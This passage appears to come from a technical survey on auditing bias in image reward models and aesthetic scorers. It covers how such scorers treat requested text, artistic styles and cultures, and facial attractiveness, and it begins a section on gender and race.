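If the prompt asks for a shop sign that reads "OPEN", a picture with that sign is more faithful than one with a blank sign or "OPNE". People would presumably prefer it too, so a higher score is neither a prediction bias nor a purpose bias. A reward model is at fault when it gives credit for words the prompt didn't ask for, or accepts words in place of the thing they name.

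Some developers reward requested text separately. *Mage-Flow* (2026) uses text-recognition software and scores each requested string $t$ by

$$p(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \text{ appears in the image} \\ \max\left(1 - \dfrac{d(t)}{|t|},\, 0\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $|t|$ is the length of the string and $d(t)$ is the edit distance, the number of letters to change, add or delete. A sign that reads "OPFN" gets 0.75. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, likewise train with a text-recognition reward that is separate from PickScore and HPSv2.1.

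A good result on a spelling check doesn't rule out a bias towards unrequested words. Mage-Flow's formula has no penalty for them, and the check in *PromptEcho* (2026) gives full marks whenever the prompt requests no text. An auditor therefore has to count unrequested words separately.

A scorer should also keep its ability to read. The projection that Materzyńska and colleagues trained to ignore spelling cut CLIP's accuracy at matching pictures of real words to their text from 76.3% to 1.4%, so a scorer with that projection could hardly judge the text on a shop sign. Lin and colleagues found a similar trade-off in BLIP, ImageReward's backbone. Training it only on images without text lowered its accuracy from 15.4% to 13.7% on questions that require reading, but slightly improved its performance on ordinary photographs. *QuISE* (2026) therefore tests its defence against typographic attacks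 both on images with misleading words and on images whose words a model must read to answer the question.

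## Testing artistic styles, subjects and cultures

Audits of style, subject and culture usually start from existing pictures, because no edit as simple as printing a word on a photograph can turn a Persian miniature into a French street scene. The auditor scores a collection, applies a cut-off used in practice, and checks which groups of pictures pass more often than the rest. The cause of a difference is harder to find, because style, subject, medium and culture tend to vary together.

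### Scoring a collection

The collection needs labels from a source other than the scorer, such as museum records, genre tags or captions. If the scorer takes a prompt, every picture should get the same one. Even "a photo" or "a painting" would favour one medium, so "a picture" is safer.

For each group, the auditor divides the group's pass rate by the pass rate of the whole collection. The result also equals the group's share of the passing images divided by its share of the collection. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

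$$\text{PMI}(g, \text{pass}) = \log \frac{P(g, \text{pass})}{P(g)\,P(\text{pass})} = \log \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid g)}{P(\text{pass})}$$

A PMI of zero means images in group $g$ pass at the average rate. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 captioned images (1%) pass. If 2,000 captions contain "harbour" and 40 of those images pass, their pass rate is 2% and the PMI is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. If 2,000 captions contain "spoon" and 5 of those images pass, their pass rate is 0.25% and the PMI is $\ln 0.25 = -1.39$.

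With natural logarithms and a small pass rate, the standard error of a PMI is roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of passing images in the group. This gives 0.16 for "harbour" and 0.45 for "spoon". The formula assumes that images are independent, so it understates the error when one artist supplies many of them.

### What passes the LAION-Aesthetics cut-off

Taylor and colleagues ran this kind of audit on LAION-Aesthetics with three collections. They used a cut-off score of 6.5, which researchers often treat as the threshold for a high-quality image, and repeated the counts for the two art collections with a cut-off of 6.

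The first art collection was 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, about one in 1,400. Almost all were by western or Japanese artists, and none came from the African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. They included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Two Japanese landscape artists, Katsushika Hokusai and Utagawa Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177.

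| Museum department | Images | Median score | Share at 6 or above | Number at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21.1% | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8.2% | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4.1% | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 3.9% | 49 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 0.7% | 13 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.11% | 0 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% | 1 |
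| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0.02% | 0 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% | 0 |

The other art collection was WikiArt, with 81,444 works by mostly western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes made up 39% of the works but 73% of those scoring 6.5 or above, a PMI of about 0.63. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high, but 208 of the 214 works by Edouard Cortès and 168 of the 170 by Antoine Blanchard did. Both artists painted city scenes. Only one of Pablo Picasso's 762 works reached 6.5, and none of Salvador Dalí's 479 did.

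The third collection was about 1.2 billion web images that LAION had already filtered at 4.5. Taylor and colleagues searched the captions for words naming groups of people and calculated each word's PMI with passing the 6.5 cut-off. Captions mentioning women had the highest PMI and were over-represented above the cut-off, while captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. Mentions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were also over-represented, while mentions of Jews and Muslims were under-represented.

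### Culture or medium?

Taylor and colleagues conclude that LAION-Aesthetics scores reflect western taste in art. They acknowledge that the model may instead just score flat, figurative pictures higher than photographs of objects, and their counts can be used to test that explanation roughly.

European Sculpture and Decorative Arts is a western collection, mostly of objects, and only one of its 37,709 images reached 6.5. At that rate, the expected number of passing images would be 0.16 for the department for Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania, and about 0.35 each for the Egyptian and Islamic departments. Zero is therefore the most likely count for all three, even if culture makes no difference. The median scores are also consistent with this, at 4.71 for the African, American and Oceanian objects and 4.72 for the European ones. Greek and Roman art, which is also western, has the lowest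 median in the museum.

The zeros for these departments are therefore poor evidence of a cultural preference. A filter would still exclude almost all of their art, whatever the cause.

The Asian department provides better evidence. It holds many Chinese and Indian paintings, which are also flat pictures, yet the works that passed were Japanese, so medium alone cannot explain the result. However, most of these works are by two artists whose prints show landscapes in clear colours. An auditor would need pass rates by country, subject and artist within the department to distinguish a preference for Japanese art from a preference for such landscapes.

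A few artists can also distort the WikiArt results. Cityscapes pass 11.7% of the time, compared with 4.9% for portraits and 3.8% for landscapes. If WikiArt classes all the works of Cortès and Blanchard as cityscapes, removing the two painters cuts the cityscape rate to 3.9%, and the apparent preference for cityscapes over landscapes disappears. The broader finding still holds, because the three genres would still supply about 68% of the passing works.

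### Photorealism, painting and anime

Taylor and colleagues suggest that LAION-Aesthetics is better described as a measure of photorealism than of beauty. Xu sees this as support for his finding that the scorer prefers an unaltered photograph to a version with lighter or darker skin. But the two results concern different things, because a scorer could penalize unnatural edits to a photograph and still prefer paintings to photographs.

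The art collections' scores only loosely fit a preference for "photorealism". The museum's European paintings have a higher median score than its photographs and score 6 or higher more than twice as often, although many of the photographs are old, which may lower their scores. In WikiArt, Impressionism has a slightly higher median than Realism (5.89 to 5.87). Hokusai's prints also fit poorly, since they look nothing like photographs. A preference for recognizable views and people would explain these results better. It would also explain the low scores for abstract art, but not Dalí's low scores, since he often painted impossible scenes realistically.

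Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) claims that LAION-Aesthetics gives disproportionately high scores to anime, casual snapshots and AI-generated images, while two newer aesthetic scorers, ArtiMuse and UniPercept, strongly favour black-and-white photographs. These claims rest on a handful of example images, and Baidu was presenting a competing scorer.

Its benchmark offers firmer evidence. Annotators with professional backgrounds in art, design and photography, many from Chinese art schools, compared images in pairs until each of 1,000 images had a grade from 1 to 10. About half the images were photographs and 23% were illustrations or anime. The rank correlation with these grades was 0.29 for LAION-Aesthetics, 0.43 for ArtiMuse, 0.45 for UniPercept and 0.74 for Baidu's own scorer. Baidu's scorer had an advantage because its developers trained it on grades they collected with the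 same method.

A low overall correlation does not reveal a taste for any particular style. For that, an auditor can convert both the scores and the human grades to percentile ranks and average the difference within each style $g$:

$$b_g = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \big[\text{rank}_{\text{scorer}}(i) - \text{rank}_{\text{people}}(i)\big]$$

If $b_g$ is $+15$ for anime, the scorer places anime 15 percentile points higher than the annotators do, which is a prediction bias relative to those annotators. A high pass rate cannot show such a bias, because people may like the favoured style just as much. Preference scorers need the same test.

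### What captions leave out

Captions include only what someone chose to mention. The caption for a picture of a bride may not include the word "woman", and the caption for a picture of a politician may give his name but not his sex. Taylor and colleagues raise this problem for race. Mentions of Asian and African people were more common above the cut-off than mentions of Europeans, but this does not show that the scorer favours pictures of Asian or African people, because captions often don't say when someone is white.

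Word searches also match captions that have nothing to do with people. "White" had a PMI of −0.95, with 9,617 matching captions above the cut-off. Only about one image in 1,900 passes, so by these figures the full collection has tens of millions of matches. Most of them surely describe things like white walls, dresses and kitchens. A search for "men" also finds "men's shoes", and plain product photographs may partly explain the word's low PMI.

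PMI is also hard to estimate for rare words. The search for "Latino" and its variants has the same PMI as "white" but only 26 captions above the cut-off, so its standard error is about 0.2, compared with 0.01 for "white". "Non-binary" has no captions above the cut-off, so its PMI has no finite value.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) also labels the people in the pictures, using an earlier LAION collection. Software found about 200 million people large enough to classify in 107.5 million images, and a second model assigned each a perceived gender and a perceived race or ethnicity. In a check on 648 images, the model's race labels agreed with human labels (kappa 0.64) about as well as two people agreed with each other (0.65). Such race labels are therefore usable for averages but often debatable for individuals.

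Girrbach and colleagues did not compare their labels with aesthetic scores. An auditor could score the same images and calculate PMI for images that show a woman instead of captions that contain the word "woman". If the value stayed high, the result would no longer depend on captions. It could still reflect clothing, pose or lighting, because pictures of women and men differ in more than gender. Abdel Magid and colleagues address this problem with matched images.

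### What a matched comparison adds

The simplest improvement is to compare like with like inside the collection. Let $q_A(m)$ and $q_B(m)$ be the pass rates of cultures $A$ and $B$ among works of the same medium and subject $m$, such as painted landscapes. The matched difference is

$$D = \sum_m w_m \big[q_A(m) - q_B(m)\big]$$

where the weights $w_m$ are the same for both cultures and add up to 1. The formula can use only combinations that both cultures have, and no amount of adjustment will help if one culture is represented by paintings and the other by pottery. To avoid mistaking one painter for a whole culture, the auditor should calculate the margin of error by resampling artists instead of individual works.

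*Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) grades critiques that vision-language models write about artworks, so it does not measure how the models score the images. Critiques of Chinese art received lower grades than critiques of western art, by 0.74 standard deviations. To check whether the mix of subjects explained the difference, the paper also compared critiques of landscapes alone, where the difference was larger, at 0.93.

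Matching within a collection still leaves differences in period, colour, condition and photography. An auditor can reduce these by generating pairs of images that show the same event in two cultures, with the same number of people, layout and lighting. However, the generator may draw one culture worse than the other. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with banku, a Ghanaian dumpling. When the prompt named only the dish and the country, the generator drew a man. When the prompt added that banku is a dumpling, it drew a dumpling, but a Ghanaian rater found it generic. A scorer would be right to give this picture a low mark, but only someone who knows the dish can tell that the mark is fair.

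### Asking people from the culture shown

Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) collected such judgments for 3,637 images in *CulturalFrames*. They wrote 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and holidays in ten countries, and four generators produced the images. Three people from the relevant country rated each image, considering both what the prompt stated and what it implied. For example, an image of a Hindu wedding should include a sacred fire even if the prompt does not mention one.

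UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained to judge images, had a rank correlation of 0.31 with human ratings of how well images matched their prompts. VIEScore, which uses GPT-4o to produce a score and an explanation, reached 0.30. The correlation between human raters was 0.38. On the overall rating, VIEScore had the highest correlation of the metrics at 0.31, compared with 0.42 between human raters, and CLIPScore and HPSv2 did worse.

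The best scorers' correlation of 0.31 is close to the 0.38 for people, but poor compared with what a perfect scorer could achieve. If single raters correlate at 0.38, a perfect scorer would correlate at about 0.8 with the average of three raters, because averaging removes much of the individual noise. However, HPSv2's figure may be too low if Nayak and colleagues pooled images from different prompts.

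They also compared UnifiedReward with its base model. Training on general human judgments, with no special focus on culture, raised the correlation with prompt-match ratings from 0.17 to 0.31. Preference training can thus improve cultural judgments without targeting them, though HPSv2's weak result suggests that it does not always do so.

In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, Chang and Chen (2026) avoided the pooling problem by comparing images made for the same prompt. They built 3,323 pairs from the CulturalFrames ratings and measured how often each scorer gave the higher score to the image that people from the relevant country had rated higher.

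| Scorer | Accuracy on cultural pairs |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 52.6% |
| PickScore | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% |
| VQAScore | 76.8% |
| Chang and Chen's model | 83.5% |

CLIPScore's accuracy is close to chance. PickScore's 68.0% is within the range of its results on ordinary preference pairs, so that figure alone is not evidence of a special weakness on cultural prompts. To test for one, an auditor would have to use the same raters, generators and scorers on prompts without cultural content and compare the two accuracies.

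The pairs also make the task easier than it sounds. Chang and Chen removed the roughly 9% of pairs with small differences in rating. Because the two images in a pair come from different generators, a scorer can also do well by recognizing the better generator. GPT-Image's average rating for matching the prompt was 0.85, while Flux, the weakest generator, averaged 0.63. A useful baseline would always choose the image from the generator with the higher average. Chang and Chen's own model, which scored 83.5%, was trained on other pairs from the same benchmark. Up to six pairs can share a prompt, so the test is fair only if no prompt appears in both the training and the test data.

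Using expert ratings does not guarantee a sound test. In *HanMoVLM*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked general vision-language models to grade 600 Chinese paintings from 0 to 5. GPT-5.1 matched the reference grade for 17.7% of them, about the same as random guessing among six grades, and Gemini 3 Pro for 33.8%. But the reference grades for genuine paintings came from auction valuations, which also depend on the artist's name and the work's history. Gemini 3 Pro assigned the reference grades for the AI-made paintings, with human experts reviewing them, which probably raised its own accuracy. The test also had no matching set of western paintings, so the low accuracies don't show that the models judge Chinese art worse than other art.

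#### When two groups of raters disagree

All these tests judge pictures of a country by the standards of people from that country. A scorer used worldwide also has to rank pictures for people who disagree. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, 2024) reports, based on more than 65,000 annotations, that preferences differ by location. For example, annotators in different places often disagreed about whether an exaggerated, stereotypical picture represents a region.

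*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026; not the Lee who wrote the Krea report) tested such disagreements with paired images. One generator made 626 images in pairs. Each pair showed an American and a Chinese version of the same idea, such as a festive meal, with the same lighting and composition. Five American and five Chinese raters answered a question about each image on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings were consistent within each group, but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12. It was this low partly because the researchers chose many of the items to divide the groups.

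Six vision-language judges from 2025 and 2026 then answered the same questions. The table shows their average distance from each group's ratings.

| Images | Distance from American raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

On Chinese images, the judges appear to agree more with Chinese raters than with American raters, but much of this comes from how the judges use the scale. They rarely gave a 1 or a 2, while American raters often gave the Chinese images low ratings. A judge that gives nearly everything a middling or high rating will be closer to the more generous group, whatever the judge's cultural preferences. On average, American raters rated the American images 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones, and Chinese raters rated them 0.85 points lower. The judges' average ratings for the two sets differed by only 0.16 points.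 Some of the difference in agreement remained when Lee and colleagues told the judges to answer as an American, with five of the six still closer to the Chinese ratings on Chinese images.

The recommendation to report agreement separately for each group of raters applies to reward models, but the numbers don't, because the questions concerned things such as whether food from a convenience store is appealing, not which image is better. If 80% of one group and 20% of another prefer image $A$, an equal mix of the two prefers it half the time, and a reward model that gives both images the same score will seem perfectly calibrated. Reporting the groups separately reveals that the model underestimates the first group's preference for $A$ by 30 percentage points and overestimates the second group's by 30.

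## Testing facial attractiveness

Many people tend to credit attractive strangers with unrelated qualities, such as intelligence. Psychologists call this the attractiveness halo effect. *What is beautiful is still good* (Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested it by having 2,748 raters judge photographs of 462 people, with and without a beauty filter. The filtered faces got higher ratings for intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness, even though no rater saw the same person in both versions. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh and Gulati, 2026) found that image generators make a similar association, based on 26,400 faces from two versions of Stable Diffusion.

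The halo might extend to the picture itself, so that annotators rate an image higher because the person in it is attractive. Something similar happens with video. Kortum and Sullivan (2010), in *The Effect of Content Desirability on Subjective Video Quality Ratings*, showed 100 people film clips at nine levels of compression. Viewers who liked a clip's content also rated its technical quality higher, and the effect could be as large as the difference between low-quality and high-quality encoding. Mannering and colleagues tested whether people show the same bias with pictures of faces, and whether scorers have learned it from people.

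### How people ranked real faces

Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The researchers told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. The other two came from a generator trained to imitate that collection. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

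The main analysis uses only the two real faces in each set, so that flaws in the generated ones cannot affect the result. For participant $i$, it averages

$$D_i = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\big(a_{ik}^{\text{higher}} - a_{ik}^{\text{lower}}\big)$$

where the two $a$ terms are that participant's attractiveness ratings of the higher-ranked and the lower-ranked real face in set $k$. If looks had no bearing on the ranking, $D_i$ would average zero. It was reliably positive under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006), and larger under the aesthetic one (p = 0.028). Faces that participants found trustworthy also tended to rank higher, though the evidence for that is weaker. Familiar faces did not reliably do so, which makes it less likely that participants were just favouring celebrities they recognized.

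Only the fidelity result is clear evidence of a halo, because putting good-looking faces first is a reasonable answer when people are asked to rank faces by aesthetic preference. One possible reason for the fidelity result is that attractive faces seem more real. In *Too beautiful to be fake*, Makowski, Te and colleagues showed people 109 real faces and told them that about half were generated. Participants more often judged the attractive faces to be real. PsyPost's *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds* reports that belief that a face was real rose steadily with attractiveness among men but followed a U-shape among women, who were also more likely to judge very unattractive faces as real.

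The p-values indicate that the tendency is reliable but don't measure its size. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have given higher ratings to the faces they had already favoured. Having a separate group rate attractiveness would remove that problem.

Differences between the photographs are harder to rule out. None of the real pictures carried CelebA's "Blurry" label, but good lighting improves both a portrait and the way its sitter looks. Such differences matter to viewers. In *The Beauty of Capturing Faces*, Redi, Rasiwasia and colleagues (2015) studied 10,141 portraits rated on a photography contest website. The ratings rose with how sharp the eyes were and how much the lighting differed between face and background, but hardly varied with the sitter's age, gender or race. The researchers didn't measure how attractive the sitters were, so their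 result doesn't contradict the halo, but it suggests that people can judge a portrait without simply rewarding youth.

An auditor could first have experts rate technical quality and then compare only faces with equal ratings. The ratings could follow *An Image Quality Assessment Dataset for Portraits* (2023), in which expert photographers judged facial detail, exposure and overall quality separately.

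### A simulated leaderboard

Leaderboards such as LMArena ask people to choose between images from two generators and convert the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often $A$ will beat $B$:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Mannering and colleagues replayed their participants' choices in random order 10,000 times, with both sides starting at a score of 1500. One pairing compared the less attractive real face from each set (average attractiveness rating 34.1) with the more attractive generated face (67.9). The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. In the reverse pairing, the more attractive real faces (63.5) finished only 12 points ahead of the less attractive generated ones (53.7), which corresponds to winning 52%.

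A straight line through these two results gives

$$\text{lead of the generated faces} \approx 19 + 3.1 \times \text{their lead in attractiveness}$$

This line is only a rough guide, because any two results fit a line. It implies that generated faces would win about 53% of the time against equally attractive real ones, so participants seem to have noticed little difference in quality. The simulation shows that attractiveness decides between images of similar quality, which is a weaker result than showing that it outweighs visible flaws.

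To support their assumption that the real photographs are better, Mannering and colleagues ran a program that detects generated images. In 87 of the 100 sets, it rated the generated faces as more likely to be fake. But such a program may pick up traces that people don't see.

The simulation also selects extreme cases, and Mannering and colleagues use it to illustrate a possible weakness of leaderboards, not to measure one. But generators do differ in how attractive their faces are. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, asked 550 American adults to rate photographs and generated faces on a seven-point scale. The prompts never mentioned looks. People rated the faces from all 23 generators compared as more attractive than the photographs, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* also found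 generated faces more attractive, but cites an earlier study of computer-generated faces that found the opposite.

### Editing forty attributes one at a time

CelebA-HQ is a set of face photographs labeled yes or no for 40 attributes, including "Young", "Wearing Hat" and "Attractive". To test the scorers, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 of these faces with a Diffusion Autoencoder, a network that encodes a face as a list of numbers and can draw a new face from a changed list. For each attribute, they shifted each face's numbers in the corresponding direction at four random strengths between −0.5 and 0.5, which gave 400 images per attribute and 16,000 in total. They gave the prompt "a photo of a face" to every scorer that takes one.

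The table shows correlations between the strength of the edit and the score. A negative value means that adding the attribute lowers the score.

| Scorer | "Attractive" | Other strong correlates |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby −0.58, Oval Face 0.49, Bushy Eyebrows 0.48 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young 0.56, Oval Face 0.55, Arched Eyebrows 0.52 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval Face 0.47, Chubby −0.45, Bushy Eyebrows 0.38 |
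| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy Nose 0.49, Chubby −0.46, Double Chin −0.35 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow Eyes −0.39, Wearing Necklace −0.34, Bushy Eyebrows 0.32 |
| CLIP | not in top five | Heavy Makeup −0.33, Bushy Eyebrows 0.33, Wearing Lipstick −0.31 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | not in top five | Blond Hair 0.37, Pointy Nose 0.35, Wearing Earrings 0.34 |

"Attractive" has the highest correlation for four of the five preference scorers, although it ties with "Pointy Nose" for MPS. CLIP shows no such pattern and gives lower scores to faces with makeup and lipstick. Since several of the preference scorers started from CLIP, their higher scores for attractive faces probably came from preference training.

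A simple penalty for altered faces cannot explain these correlations, because it would lower the score for edits in both directions. But a correlation measures how consistently the score follows the edit, not how much the score changes. The ranking of the attributes also depends on the editor, because an edit of strength 0.5 may change a face's attractiveness more than it changes a hat. Standardized paired score differences would measure the size of the effect, and human ratings of the edited faces would put the edits on a common scale.

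Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may also have changed the quality of the picture. CelebA's labels give some reason to suspect this. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) sorted the collection's 202,599 photographs into groups by their labels other than "Attractive". In the group marked by narrow eyes and blur, an estimated 27% of the women are labeled "Attractive", compared with 75% in a group marked by youth, makeup and smiling. An editing direction learned from these labels could therefore sharpen the picture while making the face more attractive.

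Extra sharpness probably doesn't explain the PickScore and HPSv2 results, however, since Xu found that both gave blurred faces higher scores. Smoother skin could explain both his result and this one. To test this, an auditor could measure sharpness and skin texture in every edited face and include them as artefact covariates. The baseline should be the face redrawn by the editor at strength zero.

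#### Four kinds of caption

Mannering and colleagues repeated the "Attractive" edits with four types of caption: an empty caption, the constant caption, a template that named the edited attribute, and a description of each image by the language model Gemma 4. The correlation persisted for PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 with all four captions. Gemma 4's detailed descriptions tended to reduce the correlation, and eliminated it for ImageReward.

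The empty and constant captions give cleaner tests because all versions of a face share one prompt. If a template or description changes with the edit, part of the change in correlation may come from arbitrary score differences between prompts. To avoid this, the auditor can describe the original photograph once, without mentioning looks, and use that description for all its edited versions.

### Unedited photographs

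Real photographs have no editing artefacts, but most preference scorers were trained only on generated images. Mannering and colleagues therefore concentrated on HPSv3, which was trained on both. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with the "Attractive" label in CelebA-HQ, and the same correlation with the beauty ratings in *SCUT-FBP5500* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2018). Those ratings came from 60 volunteers, who scored 5,500 frontal faces with neutral expressions from 1 to 5.

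If ratings and scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation $r$ means that the more attractive of two random faces gets the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For $r = 0.35$ this is 61%. Attractiveness therefore tilts HPSv3's ranking of portraits but leaves most of the variation in its scores unexplained.

Correlations on ordinary generated faces are in the same range or lower. Before trying to remove attractiveness from the scores, Mannering and colleagues scored 50,000 faces from five generators under the prompts that produced them, and estimated each face's attractiveness with a network trained on attractiveness labels. The correlations ranged from 0.07 for MPS on FLUX.2 images to 0.35 for HPSv3 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images. Combining different prompts may have weakened these correlations. The network may also have weakened them, because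 Alvero and colleagues found that automatic measures missed much of the appeal that people saw in faces from several recent generators.

#### Removing attributes one by one

Mannering and colleagues also asked which of the 40 labels best predicts HPSv3's scores for the CelebA-HQ photographs. They used LASSO, a regression with a penalty on the size of its coefficients $\beta$:

$$\min_\beta\; \frac{1}{2n}\lVert y - X\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

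Here $y$ holds the scores and $X$ the standardized labels. As $\lambda$ grows, more of the coefficients become zero. The coefficient for "Attractive" was the last to reach zero, at $\lambda = 0.63$. Those for "Wearing Hat" and "Oval Face" were the next to last, both at $\lambda = 0.25$.

Ranking first in the LASSO adds little information beyond the simple correlation. When labels are standardized, the last label to remain as $\lambda$ increases is always the one most strongly correlated with the scores. Its coefficient reaches zero when $\lambda$ equals that correlation times the standard deviation of the scores. With the scaling above, a correlation of 0.35 and a cut-off of 0.63 imply a standard deviation of 1.8 points, which is plausible for HPSv3.

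Once the regression includes "Attractive", no other label adds nearly as much. Youth and weight may still matter, because LASSO tends to keep one of several overlapping labels and drop the rest.

### Asking for an unattractive face

The generation test used ReNO, which adjusts a generator's starting noise to raise the image's reward score. Mannering and colleagues gave several generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and ran 20 optimization steps with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Average predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α, which had followed the prompt well before optimization, and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo.

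This fits the results for edited faces. HPSv2.1 may give attractiveness more weight than the request, or it may treat "unattractive" as if it were "attractive". Scoring an attractive and an unattractive face under both requests, then calculating the matching bonus $t$, would distinguish between these explanations.

### What the "Attractive" label contains

CelebA's makers say only that a professional labeling company supplied the labels. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two new annotators independently labeled 1,000 of the photographs. They disagreed about "Attractive" on 377 of them, about "Oval Face" on 466 and about "Pointy Nose" on 490. The last two figures are close to the 500 expected if both annotators had chosen labels by tossing a coin.

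That makes some of the strong correlates in the table hard to take literally. If people cannot agree on which noses are pointy, an editing direction learned from that label probably relies on other features that tend to accompany it. Park and He found "Pointy Nose" and "Oval Face" in the same cluster of labels as "Young", "Heavy Makeup" and "Wearing Lipstick". MPS's correlation between "Attractive" and "Pointy Nose" may therefore arise because the two labels produce much the same edit.

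The "Attractive" label overlaps heavily with the other labels. Park and He predicted it from the remaining 39 with 79% accuracy, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common answer. The network that Mannering and colleagues trained on the photographs reached 81%. The two tests used different models and may have used different photographs, but the comparison suggests that the other labels contain most of what a network can learn about "Attractive". In Park and He's model, youth, lipstick, makeup and an oval face made the label more likely, while a double chin, gray hair and being male made it less likely.

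In the cluster with youth and makeup, an estimated 75% of women but 28% of men are labelled "Attractive". Editing a man's face towards "Attractive" may therefore make it more feminine, so an auditor should check the results for men and women separately.

To test whether a scorer rewards anything beyond youth, thinness and femininity, an auditor can remove those from the editing direction. Let $w$ be the direction for "Attractive", and let $u_1, u_2, \dots$ be unit vectors at right angles to one another that together cover the directions for age, weight and gender. The remaining direction is

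$$w_\perp = w - \sum_k (w \cdot u_k)\, u_k$$

Human raters first have to confirm that edits along $w_\perp$ still make faces more or less attractive without changing their apparent age, weight or gender. If the raters confirm this and the reward model's score doesn't change with the edits, "prefers attractive faces" is the wrong description, and the auditor should instead report a preference for young, slim or feminine faces.

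The photographs in SCUT-FBP5500 partly test whether HPSv3 rewards only femininity. Alvero and colleagues compared three automatic measures of attractiveness on generated faces. The one based on CelebA rated women 0.45 standard deviations higher than men, while the one trained on SCUT-FBP5500 rated men 0.15 higher than women. A scorer that rewarded only femininity should agree much less with the SCUT-FBP5500 ratings, but HPSv3's correlation was the same for both collections. However, neither collection represents people in general. The volunteers who rated SCUT-FBP5500 were aged 18 to 27, and the faces are all Asian or white. The correlations between the three automatic measures were only 0.41 to 0.51, so a scorer can match one group's idea of beauty but not another's.

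### Accurate copy or prediction bias

People ranked attractive faces higher, and so did the reward models trained on their choices, so the models seem to have learned the preference from people. This may not be a problem when a reward model is used to predict which portrait users will pick. But it makes the model a poor measure of which generator draws faces with fewer flaws, since a generator could score higher just by drawing better-looking people.

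But people and scorers may agree on the direction of the preference and differ on its strength. The simulated leaderboard gives a rough human figure of 67% for faces 34 points apart in attractiveness. To predict that share, a scorer would have to rate the more attractive face higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.67}{0.33} \approx 0.71$$

on the scale used in training. In published scores, that is 0.71 points for PickScore and about 0.007 for HPSv2.1. A larger gap between such faces would be a prediction bias on top of the copied taste. HPSv2.1's gap was several times larger for the flawed but attractive face from Stable Diffusion and its counterpart from GPT-Image-2, and implied that almost everyone would choose the attractive face. No one has asked people to choose between those two pictures, but such near-unanimity seems unlikely when the attractive face has misshapen irises and unnatural teeth.

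People's choices between edited faces would give a firmer comparison. The most attractive faces deserve special attention because Gulati and colleagues found that the halo effect on perceived intelligence levels off as attractiveness rises. In the original photographs, each additional point of attractiveness was associated with 0.30 points of perceived intelligence, but after a beauty filter had raised almost everyone's attractiveness, the figure was 0.12. If judgments of image quality level off in the same way, a scorer that keeps rewarding more attractive faces would agree with people's judgments of ordinary photographs but not of the already attractive faces that generators tend to produce.

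## Testing gender, race and sexualized content

Race and gender are harder to audit than brightness or even attractiveness, because people recognize them from many cues, including hair, face shape and clothing. No single edit to an image changes them cleanly, so auditors compare matched images of people from different groups. They also have to decide when the scores should be equal, because only some prompts specify a group.

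### Choosing the standard

Suppose two images show the same hospital ward, one with a male doctor and one with a female doctor. Both match the prompt "a photo of a doctor" equally well, so a scorer should give them the same score. If the prompt is "a photo of a female doctor", the second image should score higher.

| Prompt | Expected scores for matched images |
|---|---|
| names no group ("a photo of a doctor") | equal on average |
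| names a group ("a photo of a Black doctor") | higher for the named group, by a similar margin whichever group it is |
| implies a group through known facts ("the crew of Apollo 11") | higher for the image that fits the facts |

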